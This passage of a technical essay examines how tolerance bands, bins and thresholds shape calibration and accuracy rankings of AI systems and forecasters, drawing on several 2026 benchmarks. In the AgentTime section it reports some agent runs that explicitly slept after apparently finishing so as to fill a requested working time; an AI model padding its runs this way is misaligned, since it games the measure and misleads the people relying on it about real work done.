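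Most confidence prompts don't name a band. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asks for "a probability that your answer is correct", which is perfectly clear there because the questions have four options. On a question about the price of oil, the same words could refer to any width. If the system had some band *k*₀ in mind and the evaluator scores with *k*, the measured gap splits into two parts:

$$c-h(k)=\bigl[c-h(k_0)\bigr]+\bigl[h(k_0)-h(k)\bigr].$$

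The left term is the forecaster's own error, and the right term comes from the evaluator's choice of band. If the forecaster in the table took "correct" to mean within a factor of 1.5, but the evaluator scored within a factor of 1.1, then 12 of the 55 points of apparent overconfidence would come from the forecaster's error and 43 from the evaluator's choice.

Nobody can observe *k*₀, and it may not exist, but data at several widths can show whether any single band would make the forecaster's confidences match its hit rates. Suppose the forecaster's errors have *s* = 0.2 on easy questions and *s* = 0.8 on hard ones. If it says 96% on the easy questions and 39% on the hard ones, both confidences match its hit rates at a factor of 1.5, and an evaluator only has to find out which band the confidences refer to. If it says 70% on both, its confidence matches its hit rate at a factor of 1.23 on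 the easy questions and 2.29 on the hard ones. No single band fits both, because the forecaster's confidences take no account of difficulty.

Some evaluators use token probabilities instead of stated confidence. A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, and gives each possible next token a probability. Evaluators multiply or average these probabilities over the digits of a number to measure how strongly the model favoured writing that exact number, with no tolerance for near misses. The model therefore divides probability between nearby answers such as 67 and 68, although nearly every band would accept both or neither.

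### A study that named its tolerance

Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, carried out the fullest test of tolerance-based calibration so far. They had language models score texts for qualities such as politeness or hatefulness, as social scientists now do at scale. The "truth" is a human rating rather than a future event, but the scoring problem is the same as for a forecast. A system is calibrated under a tolerance ε if, for every confidence *q*,

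$$P\bigl(|\hat y-y|\le\varepsilon\;\big|\;\text{confidence}=q\bigr)=q,$$

where ŷ is the model's score and *y* the human one. Their measure, T-ECE, is the tolerance-based ECE with a band of ±ε around the human rating.

The study covers 14 qualities, or "constructs", from nine datasets, including formality, funniness, argument quality and how far a central-bank statement leans towards higher interest rates. All are scored from 0 to 100. The study tests eight models, four through commercial interfaces and four small open ones. The prompt has each model choose the best centre for an interval of ±ε points, then give the probability that its score is "within" that many points of the true value. This prompt is much more careful than usual. It follows Gneiting's advice to tell forecasters how they will be scored, and it requests the midpoint of the modal interval, which is the best answer under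 a fixed absolute band.

Besides stated confidence, the study tests the geometric mean of the token probabilities and P(true), the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its own score is correct. The table shows selected results, averaged over the constructs. Rank correlation measures how closely a model's ordering of the texts matches the human raters' ordering, from 0 for no relation to 1 for the same order.

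| Model and signal | T-ECE | Brier score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, stated | 0.342 | 0.351 | 0.501 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, stated | 0.396 | 0.400 | 0.537 |
| GPT-5-mini, stated | 0.466 | 0.440 | 0.605 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash, stated | 0.516 | 0.495 | 0.587 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, stated | 0.459 | 0.441 | 0.418 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, P(true) | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.427 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, token probabilities | 0.180 | 0.262 | 0.427 |

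GPT-5-mini ranks the texts most accurately, but its confidence is off by 47 points on average. Wang and colleagues call this an "alignment-calibration gap" and conclude that a model can measure well without its confidence being trustworthy. A systematic bias would produce the same pattern, because a model that scores every text exactly 20 points too high has a perfect rank correlation but never comes within 10 points of the true score.

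The results for single constructs suggest that this is part of what happened. GPT-5-mini has a T-ECE of 0.077 on offensiveness and 0.780 on hate speech, with rank correlations of 0.670 and 0.627. If a model states nearly the same confidence *c* throughout a construct and has hit rate *h*, its T-ECE is |*c* − *h*| and its Brier score is (*c* − *h*)² + *h*(1 − *h*), so we can estimate *c* and *h* from the two published scores. The estimated hit rate is about 80% on offensiveness and 10% on hate speech, with stated confidence near 88% on both. Because GPT-5-mini ranks texts about equally well on both constructs, the drop in hit rate looks more like a misplaced scale than a failure to understand the texts. Wang and colleagues stretched the hate-speech ratings from another numerical scale to run from 0 to 100, and the prompt specifies only that higher means more hateful, so a model has little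 basis for placing a harmless text on that scale.

The model's confidence is still wrong, because the prompt included the tolerance and the confidence was for an estimate within it. But a few labelled examples might fix this kind of error, and they would help much less if the model couldn't distinguish hateful texts from harmless ones.

This estimate assumes that the models are overconfident, which neither score can show. The same figures would fit hit rates of 20% and 90% with a stated confidence of 12%. One caption in the paper describes GPT-5-nano as underconfident about formality. For GPT-5-mini, overconfidence is much more likely. Wang and colleagues also asked models the same question repeatedly on a smaller sample, and used the largest share of answers that fit in any window 2ε wide as a measure of confidence. For GPT-5-mini, this measure missed the hit rate by 65 points on average.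 If it had been too low, the best window would have held at most about a third of the answers, and a model whose answers varied that much would rarely be right.

To show why calibration matters in practice, the paper includes a regression of the central bank's stance on changes in consumer prices. The slope is 0.0855 with human labels, 0.0477 with GPT-5-nano's scores, and 0.0261 with only the scores whose confidence is above 90, so filtering by confidence made the estimate worse. However, the regression uses the number of sentences that score above and below 50. An answer of 70 when the truth is 55 misses a ±10 band but is still on the correct side of 50. Because the confidence was about whether an answer fell within ±ε of the truth, it could have been a poor filter for this regression even if it had been perfectly calibrated.

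Wang and colleagues say that researchers can adjust ε to their needs and give 10 points as an example. They report every result at a single tolerance, so the study can't show how much of the 0.466 would remain at ±5 or ±20.

### What a low score for token probabilities means

The token probabilities of Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, have the best T-ECE in the study, 0.180. But their Brier score is 0.262, worse than the 0.250 that anyone gets by answering 50% to everything, so the low T-ECE probably doesn't mean that a model's internal probabilities hold better information about its errors than its words do.

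Wang and colleagues also applied temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every confidence by the same constant and so pulls the confidences towards 50%. For Qwen2.5-7B's token probabilities, the corrected values have a Brier score of 0.250, the same as a constant forecast of 50%, and an ECE of 0.183. The uncorrected probabilities had an ECE of 0.194 on the same nine datasets, slightly worse than an almost constant 50%. The uncorrected probabilities seem to have scored well because they were near 50%, while the hit rates were mostly below 50% and the stated confidences well above it.

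If so, the advantage depends on the band. At a tolerance wide enough to accept 80% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, a signal that stays near 50% would be 30 points too low. Widening the tolerance should not raise token probabilities, unless naming a different ε in the prompt changes which score the model chooses. A wider tolerance should raise the model's stated confidence that the score is within ±ε.

Tests on questions with discrete answers don't show which signal is better in general. On MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam where the models got only 16% to 29% of questions right, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found a lower ECE for token probabilities than for stated confidence in every model it compared. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of models that moderate content, found a lower ECE for stated confidence in every model. A signal that gives low confidence will tend to look better on tasks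 where most answers are wrong, and a narrow band makes most answers to any numerical task count as wrong.

### Resolution collapse and the constant predictor

Since the stated confidences were so far off, Wang and colleagues tried to correct them using 1,000 labelled examples for each construct. Platt scaling, the simplest of the methods that worked, fits an S-shaped curve from the old confidence to the observed hit rate and reads the new confidence off the curve. It cut GPT-5-nano's ECE from 0.403 to 0.023. Beta calibration, a more flexible version, cut it to 0.022. But the new confidences were nearly all the same, close to the overall hit rate, which Wang and colleagues call *resolution collapse*.

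The extreme case is a constant forecaster like the flat 80% in the five-forecast example, which had an ECE of zero. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that calibration is a property of a confidence function together with a set of questions, so the same function can be badly miscalibrated on any subset. When the answers are numerical, calibration also depends on the rule for counting an answer as correct.

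A forecaster can have an ECE near zero and still be miscalibrated on both easy and hard questions. Suppose half the questions are the easy ones from earlier, half are the hard ones, and the forecaster always says 70%. A band of about a factor of 1.57 then gives an overall hit rate of 70% and an ECE of practically zero, even though 98% of the easy answers are right and only 43% of the hard ones are. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports a milder case in a real model, which was 22 points overconfident on questions with twelve options and 5 points underconfident on those with three to five. Pooling all the questions gave an ECE of 0.073, while scoring each group separately and averaging the results gave 0.143.

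The Brier score can detect a collapse because, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, explain, it separates into three parts:

$$\text{Brier}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+h(1-h).$$

Reliability is the squared calibration error. Resolution measures how much the hit rates at different confidence levels vary around the overall hit rate *h*. A forecaster that always states the same confidence has zero resolution, which is why the flat 80% had the worse Brier score despite its perfect ECE.

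Real confidence signals can have almost the same ECE but very different resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three signals with ECEs between 0.035 and 0.043. One of them, based on agreement among repeated answers, has more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a model whose stated confidence barely varied, so its ECE changed with its accuracy. The ECE was low on most images but jumped to 0.650 in very poor light. Widening or narrowing a tolerance band would also change such a model's ECE by changing its measured accuracy, without revealing anything about its confidence.

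Wang and colleagues are right that a collapse occurred, as the Brier scores show. On argument quality, GPT-5-mini's hit rate must have been about 4%, because confidences squeezed close to 50% were still off by 46 points. A constant forecast of 4% would have a Brier score of 0.037, and the Platt-scaled confidences score 0.039, so they contain almost no information about which answers are right.

When Platt scaling fits a rising S-shaped curve, it keeps the confidence values in their original order, so any information in that ranking survives. The fitted curve comes out flat when the original confidence hardly predicts success. The collapse therefore mainly shows that the models' stated confidence carried little information before scaling.

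The paper calls temperature scaling "strictly superior" because it preserves the ranking, and says that Platt and Beta scaling have disproportionately high Brier scores, but its table shows the opposite. For GPT-5-mini, the Brier score is 0.157 after Platt scaling and 0.249 after temperature scaling, and the other models follow the same pattern. This happens because the band is narrow. Temperature scaling can move a confidence towards 50% but never past it, so it can't lower a confidence of 80% to match a hit rate of 4%. In the running example, where the forecaster says 70%, temperature scaling could work only for bands wider than a factor of 1.40, where the hit rate exceeds 50%.

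When the hit rate is close to 50%, temperature scaling easily removes the average error but adds no information. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 was right in 53% of 554 placements, and its token probabilities overstated that accuracy by 44 points. Scaling removed almost all of the average gap. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one went from 64% to 62%, which is well within the noise.

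To improve calibration, Wang and colleagues propose training a small text classifier, BERT, on the scores and confidences that GPT-5-nano produces. This lowers the average ECE from 0.403 to 0.228 and the Brier score from 0.376 to 0.248, about what a constant forecast of 50% would get. Platt scaling reaches an ECE of 0.023 and a Brier score of 0.161 on the same datasets, but unlike the classifier's training targets, it requires human labels.

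### A correction fitted at one width

Recalibration also ties the confidences to the band used for fitting. Suppose a developer recalibrates the running example, counting answers within a factor of 1.25 as correct. The correction replaces each 70% with 34%, and the ECE at that width drops to zero. But 83% of the answers are within a factor of 2, so for a customer who cares about that width, the new confidence is 49 points too low. The original 70% was only 13 points too low.

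| Confidence | Gap within 1.25 | Gap within 1.5 | Gap within 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 70% | +36 | +12 | −13 |
| Recalibrated within 1.25, 34% | 0 | −24 | −49 |
| Recalibrated within 2, 83% | +49 | +25 | 0 |

Corrections also work less well when the questions change but the rule stays the same. The five-step procedure in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* removed about 49% of the calibration error when the test questions were a random share of the data, but 31% when they came from a set not used in the fitting. A developer who changes both the questions and the band will probably have to fit the correction again.

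It would be better to recalibrate the spread of the errors than a single probability. Under the bell-curve assumption, one hit rate is enough to recover *s*:

$$s=\frac{\ln k}{\Phi^{-1}\bigl((1+h)/2\bigr)}.$$

A hit rate of 34% within a factor of 1.25 gives *s* ≈ 0.5, and the formula for *h*(*k*) then gives the confidence for any other band. With real data, an evaluator can skip the bell curve and calculate the hit rates directly from past errors. Both methods require the forecaster to be consistent from one set of questions to the next, and a single *s* for all questions does not show which of them are hard.

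### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a study of AI systems that varies the tolerance band and reports calibration at each width. The closest is *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025), which scores predicted times at tolerances such as 5, 10, 30, 60 and 120 minutes. This shows how the hit rate changes with the tolerance, but none of the paper's measures uses confidence, so they can't show calibration.

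Research on written answers addresses a similar problem, because evaluators often measure how similar an answer is to a reference text and count it as correct above some cut-off. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found that for several common similarity measures, agreement with human judges depends heavily on the cut-off. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) showed that deliberately choosing correctness rules to favor a particular method improved its rank. Evaluators have at least as much freedom when they choose the width of a numerical band.

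The experiment would be easy to run. Wang and colleagues' prompt already has a slot for the tolerance, so a researcher could ask for the same scores at ±5, ±10, ±20 and ±40 points, in separate conversations, and plot the stated confidence and the hit rate against the width. If the two curves rose together but some distance apart, the model's stated confidence would respond sensibly to the width but imply errors smaller or larger than the real ones. If the stated confidence stayed near 80% throughout, the hit rate would match it at some width, and a study that happened to use that width would report excellent calibration.

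## How the choice of band changes which system ranks first

Changing the width of the tolerance band sometimes leaves the ranking of systems unchanged, and an evaluator who can't defend a particular width can use the hit-rate curves to see when this happens.

### Curves that cross

Two hypothetical systems answer the same questions about positive quantities. System A is very precise on 80% of the questions, where its signed log errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and very imprecise on the other 20%, where the standard deviation is 2. System B's log errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 on every question. Neither system is biased high or low.

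| Band | Hit rate of A | Hit rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 1.1 | 54% | 19% |
| Within a factor of 1.25 | 80% | 42% |
| Within a factor of 1.5 | 83% | 69% |
| Within a factor of 2 | 85% | 92% |
| Within a factor of 3 | 88% | 99% |

A's curve rises quickly to 80% and then slowly, because its remaining misses are so large that widening the band counts few of them as correct. B's curve rises more slowly at first but keeps rising, and overtakes A's at a factor of about 1.77. An evaluator who uses a factor of 1.1 would report that A is right almost three times as often as B, while one who uses a factor of 2 would rank B first.

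A ranks first at every width only if its hit-rate curve never drops below B's. In that case A also wins on any average penalty that grows with the log-ratio error, because each such average is a weighted sum of the miss rates at all the different widths. The mean log-ratio error gives every width on the logarithmic scale the same weight. With *t* = ln *k*, it is the area above the hit-rate curve:

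$$\text{mean}\,\bigl|\ln(x/y)\bigr|=\int_0^\infty \bigl[1-h(e^{t})\bigr]\,dt.$$

The mean error is 0.38 for A and 0.32 for B, which favours B. The median favours A, whose typical forecast is off by a factor of 1.09, against 1.31 for B. When the curves cross, no single number can show which system is better, because the answer depends on how much worse a large miss is than a small one. A crossing doesn't matter if it occurs at a band width that nobody would use.

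Widening the tolerance band can reverse which of two forecasters looks better calibrated, even when one has the higher hit rate at every width. Suppose both always state 70% confidence, and their log errors have standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.5. If forecasts count as correct within a factor of 1.23 of the true value, the more accurate forecaster has a hit rate of 70% and an ECE of zero, while the other is 38 points overconfident. At a factor of 1.68, the less accurate forecaster has an ECE of zero and the more accurate one is 29 points underconfident. The ranking flips at a factor of about 1.4.

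### Agents asked to work for a set time

Real data on several systems at several band widths are scarce, but a benchmark of how AI agents handle time provides something similar. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including coding, office work and research. Each task came with an instruction to work for a "full" stated time. Each agent tried each task at three durations, which ranged across the tasks from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents didn't state their confidence, so the results concern accuracy and not calibration.

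| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 63% | 39% | 4% |
| Runs lasting at least 0.95 times the request | 97% | 87% | 45% |
| Typical deviation factor | 1.18 | 1.77 | 2.86 |

The typical deviation is the geometric mean of the factor by which each run missed its request, or equivalently the exponential of the mean log-ratio error. All three measures rank the systems in the same order, and the 95% intervals for the deviation factors don't overlap.

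The gaps between the agents change a great deal, though. Astra is on time about 16 times as often as Fable on the 5% band, but passes only about twice as often on the one-sided rule. Sol is 41% of the way from Astra down to Fable on the 5% band and 46% on the logarithm of the deviation factor, but only 19% on the one-sided rule, which by itself would make Sol look nearly as good as Astra.

Most of this comes from small overruns. Astra missed the 5% band 247 times. It was late in 226 of those runs, 167 of them on the shortest request for the task. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko report a median of 1.15 times the request for those 167 runs, so a 15% band would have raised Astra's share of runs within the band from 63% to at least about 75%. The one-sided rule doesn't penalize any overrun, even by an agent that never stops.

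A relative band is also much stricter for short requests. 5% of a 75-second request is less than four seconds, which may be shorter than a single step of the agent's work, while 5% of a 60-hour request is three hours. No reasonable widening of the band would bring Fable level with Astra, however, because Fable's working time changes little with the time requested. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Fable worked 1.9 times as long, compared with 5.0 times for Sol and 12.1 times for Astra. Fable usually ran over on the shortest requests and stopped early on the longest, at a median of 0.3 times the requested time.

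None of the measures shows whether an agent used its time. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose transcripts Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, the agent explicitly slept after appearing to finish. Such a run may count as a hit at any band width.

### A crossing in real data

An agent is a model plus a *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step. Astra and Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex and Fable in Anthropic's Claude Code, so the harness might have caused part of the gap. To check, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks.

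Which of Fable's two versions ranks higher depends on the measure. Fable was on time more often in Claude Code (5 of 98 runs) than in Codex (1 of 98), but its typical deviation was worse in Claude Code (3.14 against 2.99). The published run times are detailed enough to count the on-time runs at other band widths.

| Band | Fable in Claude Code | Fable in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5% | 5 of 98 | 1 of 98 |
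| Within a factor of 1.5 | 28 of 98 | 23 of 98 |
| Within a factor of 2 | 37 of 98 | 44 to 46 of 98 |

The curves cross between a factor of 1.5 and a factor of 2, as A's and B's did. Two of the Codex runs hit a cut-off at exactly twice the request, and because of rounding it is unclear whether they fall inside or outside the factor-of-2 band.

The two harnesses do change order with the band in these 98 runs, but this is little evidence about the harnesses themselves, because noise alone can be expected to reorder two systems this close. The intervals for their deviation factors overlap almost completely, and a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 among six on-time runs would happen by chance about 22% of the time. The runs in the swapped harness also went through a different provider. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko repeated 35 of Fable's Claude Code runs through that provider, without changing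 the harness, the deviation fell from 3.78 to 2.95, a larger change than the one between the harnesses.

The one-sided rule erases the difference between Astra's results in Codex and Claude Code. Astra was on time in 61% of runs in Codex and 27% in Claude Code, and its deviation was 1.10 in Codex and 1.34 in Claude Code. The one-sided rule counts only early endings as misses, and no run in either harness ended early, so both versions score 100%.

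### Forecasting a runtime and recalling it

Keeping to a requested time takes control, but an agent with a clock can do it without predicting how long the task will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested prediction separately. They asked each agent how many minutes a task would take it, then ran the task in another session with no requested time or limit.

| Agent | Deviation from a requested time | Deviation of the runtime forecast | Typical forecast / actual time |
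|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.18 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.77 | 3.8 | 3 |
| Fable 5.1 | 2.86 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Fable's forecasts had the smallest typical error, even though Fable was by far the worst at keeping to a time. All three agents had a median forecast of 15 minutes, but their median runtimes were 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Fable may therefore lead partly because it was slow enough to match its forecasts.

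An earlier experiment from the same paper gives an extreme example. Two older agents, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had to rebuild programs from scratch and state at the outset how many minutes they would need. Both guessed roughly an hour and a half for almost every task, but Opus took 85 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 only 17.5. As a result, Opus's forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time on 64% of tasks and GPT-5.5's on 1%, even though Opus showed no better foresight. When Opus finished a task in under 25 minutes, its forecast was as far off as GPT-5.5's.

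A regression of log forecasts on log runtimes shows how strongly the forecasts respond to runtimes. The slope is 1 when forecasts grow in proportion to runtimes and 0 when they don't respond at all. Opus and GPT-5.5 had similar slopes, 0.24 and 0.19. The newer agents were much closer to 1 on the full set of tasks, with slopes of 0.89 for Fable and Sol and 1.12 for Astra. Sol's larger errors are thus mostly a steady overestimate, which a user could correct by dividing its forecasts by three.

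The overestimates fit those that Garikaparthi found with older models and shorter tasks. Garikaparthi's headline result, that estimates made before a task overshot the actual time by four to seven times, describes only the two commercial models. Two small open models undershot, with median ratios of 0.78 for Qwen3-8B and 0.55 for OLMo3-7B. Qwen3-8B has the best median ratio of the four models and GPT-5 has the worst, at 6.11. But GPT-5's estimates correlate best with the actual times, at 0.55, while neither open model's correlation differs significantly from zero. Qwen3-8B's estimates are about the right size but don't distinguish long tasks from short ones.

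Agents find recalling how long a task took easier than predicting it, as long as the record of their work contains clues. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the three newer agents how long 23 finished tasks had taken. When Sol could see the ordinary session record, it was typically off by a factor of 1.07. After the researchers removed timestamps and other explicit clues, Sol was typically off by a factor of 5.38, and Fable and Astra by about 2.6. Garikaparthi gave models no timing information at all and got similarly poor estimates. GPT-4o, for example, estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8.

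The ranking without clues depends heavily on ten short exam questions among the 23 tasks. Sol is clearly the worst on the full set, but Fable is the worst without those questions, with a deviation of 2.0, compared with 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. On a task that takes seconds, an estimate of one minute can be off by a factor of ten, and a few such tasks can dominate an average of log-ratio errors. A hit rate would limit their influence, as FAC2 does for air-quality modellers.

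### Two benchmarks scored at several tolerances

For *JevBench*, Feng (2026) stored the size of every error and could therefore recompute the whole ranking at any tolerance. The benchmark covers 21 small models that return probabilities for yes-or-no questions, lists of options or ordered scales. It tests whether these probabilities are *coherent*, meaning they obey the laws of probability. If a model gives 80% to "Does the customer ask for a refund?", it should give 20% to the opposite. A model that gives 25% is off by 0.05, which passes because the tolerance is 0.05. This tolerance applies to a gap between probabilities, not a forecast error, but the arithmetic is the same.

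Between tolerances of 0.03 and 0.1, the ranking barely changes. Its rank correlation with the published one stays at 0.95 or above, no model moves more than four places, and the same model stays first. Outside that range it shifts a lot:

- At 0.001, a model passes only if it obeys a law almost exactly. One called CLM, which scores each option independently and so obeys some laws by construction, rises 14 places.
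- At 0.2, the scores bunch together near the top and the rank correlation with the published ranking drops to 0.60. A model called Verdict rises 15 places, because two thirds of its violations lie between 0.05 and 0.2.

Feng's sweep is a good example for other evaluators to follow, and it is easy to run once the errors have been recorded. It also shows that a ranking can stay the same as the tolerance changes and still be useless for choosing a model. A dummy model that ignores its input and gives every answer the same probability outscores all 21 real models at every tolerance, because uniform probabilities satisfy most of the laws. Feng therefore reports accuracy and the Brier score alongside coherence.

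OfficeQA consists of 246 questions, most with numerical answers, about roughly 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins. Its scorer has built-in tolerances of 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10% relative error. *EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) used OfficeQA to test a method that lets an agent study its failures and write itself reusable instructions, or "skills". The paper compared the plain agent with agents that had learned from 5%, 10% or 15% of the questions, and with one that merged the skills from separate runs.

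| Agent | 0% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learned skills | 60.6 | 66.3 | 72.8 | 77.2 | 79.7 |
| Learned from 5% of questions | 63.4 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.6 | 80.1 |
| Learned from 10% | 65.8 | 69.9 | 76.4 | 80.5 | 82.5 |
| Learned from 15% | 64.5 | 69.9 | 75.6 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| Merged skills | 68.1 | 70.8 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 82.4 |

The merged agent leads at tolerances up to 1%, ties at 5% and trails by 0.1 points at 10%. The change of leader at 10% is meaningless because the gap is smaller than the 0.4 points that one question out of 246 is worth, and Alzubi and colleagues ran each configuration only once. The two agents were probably scored on slightly different numbers of questions. The other systems keep the same order at every tolerance, apart from one tie.

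The tolerance band changes how large the merged agent's advantage appears. It beats the plain agent by 7.5 points at 0% and by 2.7 points at 10%. (The paper's text gives 67.9% for the merged agent at 0%, a gain of 7.3 points.) In net terms, almost two thirds of the improvement at 0% comes from answers that were already within 10% and became exact. This is a real gain when the question asks for a printed figure, since misreading a digit or taking a number from an adjacent table cell is a mistake however small the error. Nobody can expect a forecast to be exact, so an evaluator of forecasts would care much more about the 2.7-point gain at 10%.

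The tolerances also shape what the agent learns. During training, Alzubi and colleagues average over five tolerance levels, giving more weight to the strict ones, and treat a score below 0.8 as a failure for the agent to learn from. An answer that is off by 1% scores 0.7, so it counts as a failure. *SkillSmith* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later method tested on the same benchmark, gives the five published levels equal weight. It uses the same cut-off of 0.8, so an answer within 0.1% passes, but one that is off by 1% fails. Its published accuracies, such as 96.1% against 85.9% for EvoSkill with the largest model, use only the 0% level, so they don't show how much of that 10-point lead would remain at 5%.

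### Sudden jumps and narrow bands

A narrow band can also distort a comparison between successive versions of one system. Suppose a forecaster improves steadily, with each version halving the spread of its log errors.

| Generation | Standard deviation of log errors | Within a factor of 1.1 | Within a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4% | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 8% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 15% | 100% |
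| 4 | 0.25 | 30% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.125 | 55% | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0625 | 87% | 100% |

With the narrow band, the forecaster seems to improve little for three generations and then suddenly become good, while with the wide band it stops improving by the third generation. If the forecaster always states 70% confidence, it also goes from 15 points overconfident in the fifth generation to 17 points underconfident in the sixth when scored with the narrow band.

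Researchers debated such jumps a few years ago, when large language models seemed to acquire certain abilities abruptly as they grew. Some people took this as a sign that future abilities would be hard to predict. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric produced many of the jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, it gets a whole five-token answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, that probability rises from 3% to 59%. When Schaeffer et al. scored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by the number of wrong tokens instead of by exact match, the improvement became gradual.

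Their argument shows that a metric can create a jump, but some jumps may have other causes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test performance against models' prediction loss on their training text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, and on multiple-choice exams the pattern remained under continuous measures, including the Brier score. An evaluator who sees a jump in hit rate can run the same check by plotting the mean log-ratio error beside it. If the mean error falls smoothly, the band probably caused the jump.

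### The number of bins

Even with the band fixed, the ECE depends on how many bins the confidences are sorted into, because bins with few forecasts inflate it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system answers 200 questions with confidences spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Chance alone gives it an ECE of about 0.07 with ten equal bins and about 0.03 with two. A second system that always states 70% and is right 75% of the time has an ECE of about 0.05 in both cases, because all its answers fall in one bin. The calibrated system therefore ranks second with ten bins and first with two.

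Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, found such reversals in real models. They compared calibration error with prediction quality across versions of one image classifier, saved at different points of training on different amounts of data. Changing the number of bins in the usual ECE from 2,000 to 5 reversed the relationship, so the better predictors looked better calibrated with one number of bins and worse with the other.

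They trace the problem to incentives. A measure is *truthful* if, like a proper scoring rule, it rewards reporting the true probabilities. The binned ECE isn't, because giving every answer the same confidence reduces the noise in the hit rates. Squaring the total gap in each bin, instead of taking its absolute value, fixes this. For *n* yes-or-no outcomes with reported probabilities *u* and true probabilities *p*, the expected value of their measure is

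$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in b}(u_i-p_i)\Bigr)^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}p_i(1-p_i).$$

The right-hand sum is the noise, and it no longer depends on the reports or the bins. The left-hand sum is zero for an honest forecaster with any number of bins. In the experiments, the truthful measures showed the same trend with 5 bins as with 2,000.

This guarantee needs an adjustment when the forecaster also chooses the answer it gives a confidence for. A classifier could name an unlikely class and honestly report low confidence, which would make its score less noisy than if it named the most likely class. Answering the silver question with 5 million ounces and 0% confidence is the same trick. Lu and colleagues block it by adding a small penalty for wrong answers, 1/*n* times the error rate. Their proof covers choices among a fixed list of classes. A numerical forecast scored with a tolerance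 band raises a similar problem. The penalty would favor whichever number is most likely to fall within the band, but the evaluator would still have to choose the band's width.

### Labels with a threshold in them

Sometimes the reference answer is a proportion. If 70% of annotators call a comment hateful, the comment has a *soft label* of 0.7. Many evaluators turn soft labels into hard ones by counting anything above 0.5 as a yes, and this can also reverse a calibration ranking.

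Suppose every comment in a test has a soft label of 0.7. One system gives each comment a 70% probability of being hateful and another gives 95%.

| Truth used for scoring | Gap for the 70% system | Gap for the 95% system |
|---|---|---|
| Share of annotators who say yes | 0 points | 25 points |
| Majority label | 30 points | 5 points |

Even under a proper scoring rule, the ranking depends on whether the labels are thresholded. The 70% system has the better Brier score against the verdict of a randomly chosen annotator (0.21 versus 0.27), but the 95% system has the better score against the majority label (0.0025 versus 0.09). Thresholding changes the event from "a random annotator says yes" to "most annotators say yes", and a 70% probability is a good forecast of the first event but a poor forecast of the second. As with an unstated tolerance band, the evaluator can tell which system is better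 calibrated only if the prompt specified which event to forecast.

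## Interval coverage, where the probability is fixed and the width varies

A prediction interval leaves no tolerance band unstated, because the answer includes the range that the probability refers to. The evaluator fixes the nominal level instead of the width, so nobody has to decide how close an answer must be to count as correct.

The evaluator still has to choose the level, though, and the size of the gap between it and the coverage depends on that choice.

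### One forecaster at five nominal levels

Suppose a forecaster's errors follow a bell curve, but the forecaster underestimates their spread, so that its stated standard deviation is a fraction *r* of the true one. A correct central interval at nominal level *p* would extend *z* true standard deviations on either side of the forecast, where

$$z=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+p}{2}\right).$$

This forecaster's intervals extend only *rz*, so their coverage is 2Φ(*rz*) − 1. The table uses *r* = 0.5.

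| Nominal level | Coverage | Gap | Misses compared with the expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26% | 24 points | 1.5 times |
| 80% | 48% | 32 points | 2.6 times |
| 90% | 59% | 31 points | 4.1 times |
| 95% | 67% | 28 points | 6.5 times |
| 99% | 80% | 19 points | 20 times |

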